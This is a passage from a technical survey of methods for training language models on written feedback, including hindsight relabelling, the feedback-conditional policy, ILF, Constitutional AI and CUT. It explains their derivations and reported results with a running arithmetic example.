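Here xᵢ is the relabelled instruction and question that belong to answer yᵢ, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the instructions and questions in the batch. For example, a batch might have two instructions, one asking for a wrong answer and one for a right answer. If the model assigns probability 0.2 to a wrong answer under both, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If that probability falls to 0.05 under the instruction asking for a right answer, the fraction rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. AgentHER's DPO step similarly trains the model to prefer a run under its new instruction to the same run under the old one.

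Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 12 reasoning tasks with FLAN-T5-large, a small model from Google. Its accuracy averaged 67.7%, compared with 56.2% for imitating only the right answers and 34.7% for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF. More than half of the lead over imitation came from two tasks that involved tracking shuffled objects. The method also depended heavily on its extra loss terms. On one logic task, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 48.3% without the term that keeps the sampled answers varied.

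*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts two answers into one training sequence. For the beef question, the sequence would contain the question, the label "Bad:", the answer $27.50, the label "Good:" and the answer $110. The model can therefore compare the two answers while learning to write the better one. At test time, the prompt contains the question and the label "Good:".

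Training relies on two kinds of masking. The first excludes the labels from the loss, because the model should follow them rather than write them. The second hides a random 0 to 5% of the earlier tokens from the model, because the two answers in a pair are often very similar and the model could otherwise get a low loss by copying.

Liu and colleagues hired 75 people to compare the results. For summaries, the raters preferred Chain of Hindsight in 45.3% of comparisons with RLHF, and preferred RLHF in 30.8%. For dialogue, the figures were 36.9% and 23.4%, and most of the remaining cases were ties. Chain of Hindsight also beat fine-tuning with a single label in front of each answer, by 42.3% to 29.6% on summaries. But smaller models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with ordinary fine-tuning.

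None of this tested free-form judgments, because Liu and colleagues filled in templates such as "a good summary" and "a worse summary" from existing ratings. The words therefore contained no more information about an answer than its rating did. More varied templates helped only a little. When people compared them directly with bare good and bad labels, they preferred the varied templates about 15% of the time and the bare labels about 11%, and saw no difference in the rest.

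### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo and colleagues took the step to free-form judgments in 2025 with a method they call the feedback-conditional policy. Its starting point is the rule of probability from the first section, which gives the distribution of answers that go with a particular judgment:

p(y | x, j) = π_ref(y | x) × p(j | x, y) / p(j | x)

The reference policy π_ref is the model before training, and p(j | x, y) is the probability that the judge writes j about answer y. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. The distribution starts from the reference policy's probabilities and gives extra weight to answers that are likely to receive judgment j. If j is praise, written j⁺, those should mostly be good answers.

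The same distribution solves a familiar problem. It is the policy that maximises

E[log p(j⁺ | x, y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

which is the RLHF objective with the log-probability of praise as the reward. Optimising this directly would require knowing how probable the judge was to write those exact words. A human judge can supply a comment but has no idea of its probability. The judge also sees only finished answers, so the formula can't guide the model one token at a time.

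Luo and colleagues avoid both problems by fitting the distribution with maximum likelihood. They sample an answer from the reference policy and collect a judgment of it, which gives a sample from p(y, j | x). Drawing the judgment first from p(j | x) and then the answer from p(y | x, j) would produce pairs with the same distribution. Each recorded answer is therefore a sample from p(y | x, j), where j is the judgment it received.

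Ordinary fine-tuning on such samples is enough. For any judgment, the KL divergence from the target distribution p(y | x, j) to the model π(y | x, j) equals a constant minus the average of log π(y | x, j). The loss is simply

L = −E[log π(y | x, j)]

averaged over the collected triplets. Nobody has to sort the judgments into good and bad for this loss, and a mixed judgment needs no special treatment.

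### From one good answer in ten to nine

To illustrate the effect of conditioning on praise, suppose that one answer in ten is good, and that the judge praises 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. Praised good answers are then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of all answers, and praised bad answers are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Half of the praised answers are good, so a model that fits the data perfectly will give a good answer half the time when its prompt contains praise.

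In the next round, the model generates new answers with praise in its prompt, the judge evaluates them, and the model is trained again. Good answers that receive praise now make up 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the total, and bad answers that receive praise make up 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so 90% of the praised answers are good. A third round would raise this to 98.8%. Each round multiplies the odds of a good answer by nine because the judge praises good answers nine times as often as bad ones.

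After k rounds, the probability of an answer is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × p(j⁺ | x, y)ᵏ. This is also the solution to the RLHF objective with the KL penalty divided by k. Each further round therefore has the effect of weakening the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, and shifts probability towards the answers the judge praises most reliably. Whether this leads to reward hacking is discussed later.

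Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves a more general result about imitating successes. If each whole answer counts as a single choice, then exact conditioning on success raises the success rate by

relative gain = variance of the success rate across answers / (average success rate)²

In the example, where success means praise, the average praise rate rises from 0.18 to 0.5, a relative gain of 1.78. This gain equals the variance of the praise rate divided by the square of its initial average (0.0576 / 0.18²). Because a variance can't be negative, perfect conditioning can never make praise less likely.

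However, it can achieve almost nothing. Russo gives the example of two choices that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. If the policy starts by picking each equally often, imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%, while always taking the better choice would give 50.5%. The improvement is also small when a judge praises nearly everything. With praise for 90% of good answers and 80% of bad ones, the share of good answers in the example would rise from 10% to only 11%.

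### Two stages of training

Luo and colleagues start with an offline stage, in which Qwen2.5-7B writes eight answers to each question. They drop questions whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keep one right and one wrong answer to each of the others. GPT-5-nano writes the judgments, in the same vague style that made forward prediction collapse. They put the judgment before the question, between special markers, and train the model on the answer in a single pass through the data.

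The online stage then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a favourable judgment from a pool collected earlier and put it in the prompt.
2. Sample four answers to each question.
3. Ask GPT-5-nano for a fresh judgment of each answer.
4. Fine-tune the model on the answer with the fresh judgment in the prompt, in place of the praise.

Suppose the prompt asks for an answer that is "correct and clear", and the model writes $27.50. If the judge calls this wrong, the model learns to write $27.50 when the prompt contains that complaint. If the model writes $110 and the judge praises it, the model learns to write $110 when the prompt contains that praise. Over many rounds, prompting the model with praise should come to produce answers that the judge praises.

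Luo and colleagues describe the method as working without verifiers, conversion to scores or data filtering. That is true of the loss but not entirely of their experiments, which used known solutions to choose the offline answers, gave the judge the correct final answer, and used scores from GPT-5-nano to determine which judgments went into the favourable pool. A company with only customer comments would need substitutes for all three.

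### Results

The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on five mathematics and three general reasoning benchmarks. GRPO used scores from the same judge.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Fine-tuning on right answers only | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Fine-tuning on right answers, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
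| Feedback-conditional policy, offline then online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

The online version of the feedback-conditional policy matches GRPO on mathematics. Its 0.3-point lead means little, since it was ahead on three of the benchmarks and behind on two. Its score also depends on the training schedule, rising from 35.3% with smaller batches of questions and one update per batch of fresh answers to 38.7% with larger batches and four updates each. Judgments in the style of an ordinary user lowered the score a little.

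The offline gain of 1.8 points seems very small compared with what the theory predicts. Half of the answers in the offline data were right, and the judge knew the correct results, so a model that fitted the data perfectly should almost always be right on those training questions when prompted with praise. But the formula describes an ideal fit. To answer new questions correctly, the model must be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one while writing it, and adding "correct and clear" to a prompt doesn't improve its mathematical ability.

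The online stage may do so much better partly because it is closer to reinforcement learning than it appears. Russo proves that imitating successful answers, with fresh samples for every update, moves the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The online stage does roughly this for prompts that contain praise, because it continues to train the model on those prompts only with answers that earn fresh praise. If so, a tie with GRPO is not very surprising. The main difference is that the model also trains on the other answers, under the complaints they received.

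### Asking for a bad answer

Luo and colleagues tested whether the model follows the judgment by changing the judgment in the prompt. The model scored 68.5% on MATH-500 when the judgment was full praise and 17.1% when it called the answer incoherent and incomplete. The base model scored 63.8%. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B that had not been trained on judgments in this way scored between 76% and 78% whatever the judgment, so the effect comes from the training.

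A chatbot that reads "you forgot to multiply by the weight" in a conversation should take it as advice and answer $110. Hindsight relabelling instead trains the model to treat the same words as a description of the answer to write. Hübotter and colleagues describe this as the difference between treating feedback as part of the state and treating it as a goal. The special markers help the model distinguish the two uses. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained to be so receptive to judgments may follow even mistaken ones.

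Control over the answers was strong but imprecise. With a test judgment that described the answer as correct and clear but with superfluous code, the share of answers containing code rose to 74.3%, as intended, but accuracy fell to 53.9%. With another that described the answer as correct but verbose, accuracy was 61.1%. Perfect conditioning would have kept accuracy high in both cases, since both judgments described the answer as correct. The model seems to have learned looser associations, perhaps including one between code and mistakes, since 55.6% of its answers contained code under the harsh judgment and only 22.7% under praise.

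A more serious failure appeared in the online stage when many of the favourable judgments praised answers for being concise. Given such praise as an instruction, the model wrote shorter answers, the judge called those concise too, and training on them made the model's answers to that instruction shorter still. The average length kept falling and the loss became unstable. When Luo and colleagues removed judgments about length from the pool, answers grew steadily longer instead, as they often do when reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning.

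This collapse follows the same arithmetic as the example with good answers. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by its chance of receiving the requested judgment. If that judgment is "correct and concise", repetition favours concision as well as correctness, and a very short answer is much easier to find than a correct one. A remark that is harmless on one answer becomes a strong preference after many rounds. Someone therefore has to decide which kinds of praise are safe to request, which is some of the work that written judgments were supposed to save.

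### Does the method teach bad answers?

Hindsight relabelling raises the probability of wrong answers, but because the complaint comes before the answer, the model can learn to give wrong answers only when it sees a complaint. If it learns this perfectly, training on wrong answers does not harm its answers under praise. In the forward-prediction loss with two terms, the wrong answer comes before the complaint, so the model learns to give it without seeing a complaint first.

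Training doesn't force the model to use the judgment, because the same weights produce the answers under every judgment. Most of "5 × 5.50 = $27.50" is easy to predict from the question alone, and a vague complaint may add very little. The quickest way to lower the loss is then to make the wrong answer more probable in general. If the model ignores the judgments entirely, training amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of right and wrong answers. Judgments are more useful here when they help to predict the answer, and "forgets to multiply the total amount of pounds" should do this better than "incorrect and poorly reasoned". Contrastive losses also help, since they directly penalise the model for giving the same answer under different instructions.

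The evidence on how much leaks is mixed. The gap between 68.5% and 17.1% shows that the model keeps the two kinds of answer largely separate. But in Luo and colleagues' offline stage, fine-tuning on right answers alone beat training on right and wrong answers with their judgments by 1.6 points in mathematics and 1.1 in general reasoning, so the wrong answers brought no visible benefit and may have done slight harm. Zhang and colleagues saw a large gain from keeping the wrong answers, but they also used the contrastive loss and repeated rounds of fresh answers. Xu and colleagues ran hindsight relabelling as a baseline, alongside several other methods covered later.

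Luo and colleagues tested the trained model with praise, harsh criticism and mixed judgments in the prompt, but report no score for it with no judgment. Any leak would probably be most visible there, because a bare question doesn't steer the model towards its good answers. Anyone who didn't know about the model's training would also naturally ask it a bare question. Luo and colleagues suggest training with an empty judgment in some cases, as a neutral setting, but leave this for future work.

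### Praise has to come from somewhere

Conditioning can only reweight answers that the model already gives. If the model never writes $110, that answer's probability in the formula is zero, and no amount of praise will raise it. Rare answers can become common, but this takes several rounds. If one answer in a thousand is good and the judge is the same as before, conditioning on praise gives good answers 0.9% of the time after one round and takes four rounds to pass 50%. These figures assume a perfect fit, which is hard to get from a handful of praised examples.

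The training data must also include praise. Maximum likelihood determines the model's behaviour only for judgments in the training data. If every answer there gets a complaint, the model's response to a prompt with praise depends on how it generalises.

Luo and colleagues hope that the method generalises well, and compare it to image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after seeing bananas and surfers only in separate pictures. Similarly, a model that has seen one program judged correct but slow and another judged fast but faulty might write one that is correct and fast. This is plausible for qualities like style or length, but less so for a mathematical step that the model has never taken. The experiments provide little evidence on this, because the offline data left out every question for which no correct answer had been sampled.

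### Good outcomes by luck

Researchers in robotics and game playing have studied a closely related method, in which a policy learns to predict its actions from the reward that followed and is then asked for a high reward. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) notes that this works best when actions have predictable results and the data come from near-expert behaviour, and that versions with repeated online training can diverge when results are random.

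Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) illustrate the problem in *You Can't Count on Luck* with a small gambling game. The game has a safe action, which always pays 1, and two gambles. The first gamble pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and the second never pays exactly 1. If the data contain all three actions equally often, two-thirds of the runs that paid 1 come from the safe action and one-third from the first gamble. A policy that imitates these runs earns 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 ≈ −0.17 on average. More data doesn't help, because a third of the runs that paid 1 would still be lucky gambles.

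This is consistent with Russo's guarantee, because the chance of receiving exactly 1 rises from 50% to 83%. But the label "paid 1" doesn't record how much the gamble loses the rest of the time. A label of "praised" has the same weakness if some answers delight the judge occasionally and are terrible otherwise.

Demanding higher praise can make this worse. Russo considers scores between 0 and 1, where one option reliably scores around 0.9 and many others average 0.5 but range from near 0 to near 1. The reliable option is the most likely to clear a moderately high bar. If the bar is 0.99, however, the reliable option clears it only about 1.5% of the time, while a typical volatile one clears it about 6% of the time. A prompt that asks for "flawless" work could favour erratic answers for the same reason.

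Single answers avoid one source of luck, because adding a token to the text always has the same result. An answer that was right once will be right again, although the judge's assessment may vary. Conversations and web agents don't avoid this luck, because the next step depends on what a user says or a website returns. An agent may guess a setting, happen to be right and receive a very favourable judgment for a method that usually fails.

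Paster and colleagues deal with luck by grouping runs that reflect similar behaviour and conditioning on the group's average reward instead of a single run's reward. In the gambling game, this method scored the maximum of 1.0, compared with −0.02 for ordinary conditioning. A version for written judgments would probably need several attempts with the same plan and a judge who sees all of them before writing a judgment.

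## Pseudo-improvement: training on answers rewritten to satisfy the judgment

Pseudo-improvement rewrites a faulty answer to try to improve it, then trains the model to give the rewritten answer when prompted with the question alone. Hindsight relabelling, by contrast, can only change how often the model gives answers it already gives.

The standard version is Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) developed it for summaries, building on the group's smaller 2022 study. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied it to code.

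### One round of ILF

1. The policy answers an instruction.
2. A judge writes a judgment of the answer.
3. A refinement model reads the instruction, the answer and the judgment, and writes several refinements.
4. A selector picks the best refinement.
5. Fine-tuning makes that refinement more probable given the instruction alone.

The refinement model can be the policy itself, a larger model, or one trained specially for rewriting. The process can then be repeated with the improved policy, although the main experiments used only one round.

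In the beef example, suppose the refinement model reads the complaint about "5 × 5.50 = $27.50" and produces four rewrites:

- 5 × 4 = 20 pounds, and 20 × 5.50 = $110.
- 5 × 4 = 20 pounds, and 20 × 5.50 = $100.
- James bought 5 × 4 = 20 pounds of beef.
- 5 × 5.50 = $27.50, including the weight of the beef.

If the selector picks the rewrite that reaches $110, the new training example is the question followed by that solution, without the old answer or the complaint.

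However, the selector may not pick it. For summaries, Scheurer and colleagues asked a language model whether the new text incorporated the feedback, and scored the text by the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The rewrites that end in $100, end in $110, and stop at 20 pounds all incorporate the complaint equally fully. To tell them apart, the selector also has to check the answer itself.

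### Why imitate only the best one?

The mathematical case for ILF begins with an ideal distribution of answers, in which better answers are more probable:

p*(y′ | x) = exp(β R(x, y′)) / Z(x)

R is the quality of an answer, β controls how strongly the distribution favours quality, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The aim is to minimise KL(p* ‖ π). Ordinary fine-tuning on answers drawn from the target distribution would do this, as with the feedback-conditional policy, but drawing answers from p* requires knowing the quality of every possible answer.

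Importance sampling gets around this by drawing from a different distribution and weighting each sample to correct for the difference. ILF draws from the refinement process:

q(y′ | x) = Σ π(y | x) × p(j | x, y) × r(y′ | x, y, j)

where r is the refinement model and the sum runs over all possible answers y and judgments j. For refinements y′₁, y′₂ and so on drawn from q, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ wᵢ log π(y′ᵢ | x), with wᵢ = p*(y′ᵢ | x) / q(y′ᵢ | x)

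It is easy to sample from q but not to calculate it, because one refinement could have come from a vast number of answers and judgments. Scheurer and colleagues therefore assume that q is the same for every sampled refinement, on the grounds that human feedback is good enough to make the samples about equally good. With q out of the way, they rescale the weights to add up to one:

wᵢ = exp(β Rᵢ) / Σₖ exp(β Rₖ)

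Suppose three refinements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. With β = 1 their weights are 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, so all three matter. With β = 10 the weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. As β grows without limit, the best refinement gets all the weight and the loss becomes

L = −log π(y′_best | x)

This is fine-tuning on the selected refinement, which is step 5.

### Where the derivation can fail

The assumption that q is constant is implausible. A refinement model may write one correct solution nine times as often as another that is just as good. Proper importance weights would cancel out this difference, but with the simplified weights the policy trains on the common solution nine times as often. With many samples and a finite β, the simplified procedure fits a distribution proportional to q(y′ | x) × exp(β R) instead of p*. This may be desirable, because the distribution has the same form as the solution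 to the RLHF objective, with the refinement process in place of the reference policy. It therefore gives more probability to text that a language model would plausibly write. The ideal distribution p*, by contrast, would give a bizarre answer the same probability as a normal one with the same score.

Like conditioning on praise, importance sampling can't supply a good answer that was never sampled. Rescaling hides this problem because the weights for each question add up to one, however poor the refinements are. If all four refinements of the beef answer are wrong, the least bad one gets a weight of 1, the same as a perfect solution to another question.

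The derivation also needs R to measure the quality of the refinement, but for summaries the selector estimates whether the refinement incorporates the judgment. The two differ whenever the judgment is mistaken or incomplete. Letting β go to infinity makes these errors more harmful, since a slightly inflated score can then give one refinement all the weight.

Scheurer and colleagues claim as one advantage of ILF that it yields a diverse set of good answers, while reinforcement learning looks for the best policy. The limit of infinite β is also hard to reconcile with this claim, because the ideal distribution then contains only the highest-scoring answers. Any diversity in practice comes from sampling only a few refinements for each question, so that the highest-scoring one varies.

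### Summaries, and how much the judgment helped

This works only if the refinement model can follow a judgment. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by asking models to remove up to three specific offensive words from a sentence containing up to ten. The result had to match the target sentence exactly. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, succeeded 1.2% of the time in its smallest version, 8.2% with 6.7 billion weights, and 38.5% with 175 billion. Additional training in following instructions didn't help the largest model, which then scored 35.8%.

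Scheurer and colleagues used only the largest models for their main experiment, which was on summarising Reddit posts. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 called FeedME summarised 5,000 posts, and paid annotators described the most important shortcoming of each summary. FeedME then wrote five refinements of each summary. To see what the judgments contributed, the researchers had people compare several kinds of rewrite with the original summaries.

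| Rewritten summary | Preferred to the original (%) | Fixes the judge's main point (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the judgment | 59.4 | 30.8 |
| With the judgment, picked at random | 63.9 | 49.6 |
| With the judgment, best of five by the selector | 69.1 | 57.4 |

About half of the improvement over an even split came from just asking the model to try again, and the rest came in roughly equal parts from the judgment and the selector. Even after selection, more than 40% of the refinements missed the main point of the judgment. People who wrote summaries from scratch, without reading any judgment, addressed that point 74% of the time.

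The selector was fairly weak. People preferred its choice to a randomly chosen refinement 56% of the time, while picking the longest refinement did better, at 65%. Scheurer and colleagues kept the language model as selector and considered length a task-specific heuristic. In their 2022 study, they had compared numerical representations of the texts to pick the refinement closest in meaning to the judgment. On the new data, this method did no better than chance. They attributed the difference to who wrote the judgments. In 2022 they had written the judgments themselves and had often said what the new summary should contain.

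For the final step they fine-tuned the original 175-billion-weight GPT-3, since OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning of FeedME. The results improved steadily as the number of judgments rose from 100 to 5,000. With all 5,000, people preferred the model's summaries to human ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% after fine-tuning on human summaries, 27.3% after fine-tuning on FeedME's unimproved summaries and 22.5% for FeedME itself. Each figure has a standard error of 1.6 or 1.7 points, so the lead over fine-tuning on human summaries is suggestive at best. Fine-tuning on the unimproved summaries, without any judgments, produced more than half of the gain over FeedME.

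The best-known result from this work is that people preferred the model's summaries to human ones 50.8% of the time. Scheurer and colleagues achieved this by training a separate reward model on preferences between summaries, then using it to choose one of 64 summaries that the ILF model wrote for each post. The 50.8% comes from a separate evaluation with different summaries for comparison, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 31.3%. Choosing among 64 of FeedME's summaries in the same way, without ILF, had already beaten every fine-tuned model that wrote a single summary. The combination shows that written judgments and preferences can complement each other, but much of the improvement came from a scalar reward.

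### Programs, and the 22% that was not the starting point

Code suits ILF better because tests can select the rewritten answers. Chen and colleagues used a collection of 974 short Python tasks, each with three tests, and CodeGen, a model with 6.1 billion weights. They kept the tasks on which CodeGen failed in all 30 attempts. For each, they asked annotators to choose a program that looked easy to fix and explain its faults. One task was to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. CodeGen's program added up the three lowest numbers of any sign, and the annotator's judgment was that it "needs to disregard negatives and 0".

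With one example in its prompt, CodeGen turned such judgments into a working program only 2.0% of the time. The rate fell to 0.4% when the judgments were swapped with those of other programs, so relevant judgments did help. Chen and colleagues then trained a copy of CodeGen to rewrite programs, using human-written corrections for 44 tasks, and its success rate on other tasks rose to 19%. The word-removal test's conclusion that only very large models can use judgments therefore seems to apply to prompting the models of that time, not to models trained to use judgments.

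The trained refinement model wrote 30 rewrites for each of 128 further tasks and solved 78 of the tasks at least once. CodeGen's own score on these tasks was 0% because the researchers had picked tasks it failed. They trained the final model only on one working rewrite for each of the 78 tasks. The table gives, for 100 other tasks, the percentage chance that one program passes all the tests (pass@1) and that at least one of ten does (pass@10).

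| Fine-tuning data | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 59 |
| The collection's own solutions | 22 | 63 |
| Judgments and rewrites by InstructGPT | 25 | 59 |
| Rewrites by the human annotators | 33 | 68 |
| ILF | 36 | 68 |

*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), which combines the work on code and summaries, describes this as a rise from 22% to 36%. But 22% is the score after fine-tuning on the collection's own solutions, which lowered pass@1 from the original model's 26%. ILF therefore gained 10 points over the original model, which is still a lot for 78 examples. The 3-point lead over human rewrites is less convincing with only 100 test tasks.

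Chen and colleagues count 122 judgments, 44 for training the refinement model and 78 for the final training set. This count leaves out the judgments that people also had to write for the 50 tasks where no rewrite passed. Rewrites were less likely to pass when a judgment covered more bugs, so Chen and colleagues suggest giving the refinement model one correction at a time.

Chen and colleagues suggest that CodeGen learned more from corrected versions of its own programs than from the collection's solutions because the corrected versions required smaller changes to its weights. They found that the collection's solutions included more programs that were very improbable under CodeGen. With summaries, however, fine-tuning GPT-3 on the refined versions moved it further from its starting point than fine-tuning on the human ones, as measured by KL divergence in both directions, even though the refined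 versions were easier for it to predict. Scheurer and colleagues had expected the opposite. One possible reason is that a model learns easier material more thoroughly.

### Constitutional AI: the model as its own judge

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used the same mechanism on a much larger scale, with no human judge, to try to make a helpful chatbot less harmful. Their "constitution" was a set of 16 short principles.

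The process starts with a chatbot trained only to be helpful and a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot recommends an app. The chatbot is then prompted, using a principle drawn at random, to identify what is harmful about its answer. It writes that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It then rewrites the answer to remove the harm and advises against the plan. The chatbot repeats the critique and revision with newly drawn principles until it has made four revisions.

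Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 prompts and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four steps, instead of selecting the best. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful. The resulting model was less harmful but also less helpful than the original chatbot, and more harmful than a chatbot trained with human feedback on both qualities. Reinforcement learning starting from this model then produced most of the improvement.

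The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Later revisions raised the preference-model scores for harmlessness but lowered those for helpfulness. This is expected when answers are judged for only one kind of fault, because each rewrite is another chance to remove something, and removing useful material doesn't count as a fault.

When Bai and colleagues skipped the critiques and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse but large models did about as well. In samples from their largest model, the critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. The instruction to remove harmful content was apparently enough. Similarly, the summaries improved without any judgment. A judgment helps most when it identifies something the rewriting model would not have noticed, such as a bug that CodeGen missed 30 times in a row. Bai and colleagues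 kept the critiques partly because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

Developers still use this approach. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites Apertus, a Swiss language model whose developers used principles derived from Swiss constitutional values. It also warns that training on a lot of machine-written text can make smaller models collapse, as happened with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.

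### When a refinement is not an improvement

Xu and colleagues call the rewritten text a "pseudo improved response" because ILF relies on the assumption that a judgment leads to a better answer. The three failed rewrites of the beef answer show how this can go wrong: one fixes the weight but gets the multiplication wrong, one stops halfway, and one repeats $27.50 in new words. Fine-tuning on any of them would train the model to imitate it.

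A refinement can also fix only what the judge mentioned and leave other errors in place. The annotators who judged the Reddit summaries named one shortcoming per summary. If a summary left out the main event and got a date wrong, the annotator might mention only the missing event, and a faithful refinement might add the event but copy the wrong date. Training on that refinement would then make the wrong date more probable, although the annotator never approved it.

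Where tests exist, they remove many of these failures. They would reject $100 and accept $110, whatever the refinement model did with the complaint. But passing a test doesn't show that the judgment helped. Chen and colleagues found that InstructGPT, which they tried in place of the annotators, often wrote a correct program after an incorrect or irrelevant judgment. This hardly matters for ILF, which leaves the judgments out of the fine-tuning data, but it matters much more if the judgments themselves are used as training data.

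*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) addresses this by filtering the judgments, which come from a weaker model than the one being trained. The stronger model revises its answer after reading each judgment. The judgment is kept only if the revised answer is correct and the judgment passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness as guidance. Without that check, a judgment such as "please look at your working again" would pass whenever the stronger model happened to find its own mistake.

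For the many tasks that have no correct answer to check against, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) scores a judgment by how often refinements based on it beat the original answer. The model that wrote the original answer produces five refinements from the same judgment, and Qwen-2.5-72B, a larger model, compares each with the original. It compares each pair in both orders, because language models can favour an answer for its position. If the refinements win seven of the ten comparisons, the judgment scores 0.7, and this score is the reward used to train a model to write judgments. Averaging over five refinements makes it less likely that one lucky rewrite will give a useless judgment a high score, but the score still depends on Qwen's preferences.

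A filter can also let through examples that are wrong or don't help. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) tried the method on a model that both draws and assesses images. If the model rejected its own picture, it wrote a critique, used it to revise the prompt, and drew a new picture from the same random starting noise. Only pictures that passed a second assessment entered the training set, paired with the original prompt. Fine-tuning on them did not improve the model's pictures in any variant tried. This may be because the model was selecting from its own pictures, so the filter could catch only the faults the model could detect.

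All these filters reintroduce a score into a method that was appealing because it used words. A test result is 0 or 1, the selector for summaries gives a probability, and Qwen's comparisons produce a fraction. In ILF, the refinement model proposes answers based on the judgment, and the policy learns the ones selected by the score.

The judgment can still reduce the number of attempts needed to find a correct answer. Without it, one could sample many answers to the original question and train on those that pass the tests. If one answer in a thousand is right, that takes about a thousand attempts per training example, whereas a judgment that raises the success rate of rewrites to one in five reduces this to about five attempts and one judgment. Where there are no tests, the benefit is less certain, because more candidates help little if the selector does only slightly better than chance. Some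 later methods train on every rewritten answer instead of choosing a winner, and compare each answer's score with a baseline. They have much in common with self-distillation and are discussed with it below.

### What happens to the wrong answer

ILF discards the original answer once the selector has made its choice. Xu and colleagues consider this its main weakness, since learning from mistakes is supposed to be the point of feedback. Chen and colleagues see it more favourably because the mistakes determine what the refinements correct, so the training data concentrates on faults the model actually has.

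Fine-tuning on "5 × 4 = 20 pounds" makes the token "4" more probable after "5 ×". Because the probabilities must add up to one, other tokens become less probable, including the "5.50" that led to $27.50. How much each one falls depends on how probable it was, not on whether it was wrong. If a model often began correct solutions with "5 × 4" and just as often with "5 × $22", using the price of a four-pound pack, it would become less likely to use the second beginning, although that also leads to $110. The judgment contained the information that "5.50" was a mistake and "$22" was not, but it is no longer in the training data.

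The method also wastes positive judgments. If the judge approves of an answer, there is nothing to rewrite, so the versions of the method for code and images produce no training example. A model that gets a type of question right half the time is trained on corrections to its wrong answers but not on its right ones.

One way to keep the faulty answer is to give both versions to DPO, with the refinement as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. Xu and colleagues credit this idea to *Constructive Large Language Models Alignment with Diverse Feedback* (2023), which collects refinements for problems of medium difficulty, critiques for easy ones and plain preferences for hard ones. The loss for one pair is

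L = −log σ(c × [log (π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)) − log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and c is a positive constant. At the start of training, π equals π_ref, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. It falls as the policy raises the probability of the refinement relative to the original, compared with where the two started.

Refinements suit this loss because they often begin like the original. "5 × 5.50 = $27.50" and "5 × 4 = 20 pounds, and 20 × 5.50 = $110" share the opening "5 ×", whose probability appears in both halves of the bracket and cancels. The training signal starts at the next token, where the first answer goes wrong. Two unrelated answers to the same question might differ from the first word onward, for reasons that have nothing to do with quality.

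DPO depends more than ordinary fine-tuning on the rewrite being better than the original. If the rewrite is worse, ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate a bad answer, while DPO also pushes it away from a better one. Xu and colleagues tried both versions as baselines, and their results are in the comparison of methods.

DPO also doesn't separate the words at fault from the rest of the text after the two answers diverge. If a judge objects to one figure in the second sentence of a long report and likes the rest, DPO lowers the relative probability of everything in the original from that figure on, including the paragraphs that the refinement model copied word for word.

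## Using the judgment to find and penalise the faulty words

Contrastive Unlikelihood Training (CUT), proposed by Xu and colleagues, tries to lower the probability of only the words that a judgment's criticism applies to. Judgments rarely quote those words, so CUT first has to find them. For example, the judgment "Forgets to multiply the total amount of pounds" has no words in common with the faulty "5 × 5.50 = $27.50". CUT uses the model being trained to find the faulty words and needs no corrected answer.

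### Scoring the same answer twice

As in hindsight relabelling, the prompt contains a judgment and asks for an answer that matches it. The model doesn't write anything at this stage. The training program just records the probability that the model gives each token of the existing answer, once with the real complaint j⁻ in the prompt and once with invented praise j⁺. CUT marks token t as faulty if

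p(yₜ | x, j⁻, y₁…yₜ₋₁) > λ × p(yₜ | x, j⁺, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where λ is 1.1 or 1.2. *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt*, a 2024 survey, groups CUT with other methods that score text by contrasting two prompts.

Suppose that after "5 ×" the model gives "5.50" a probability of 0.6 with the complaint and 0.3 with the praise. With λ = 1.2, the threshold is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, so CUT marks the token. CUT should not mark the later token "27.50", which is likely under either judgment because it correctly completes "5 × 5.50 =".

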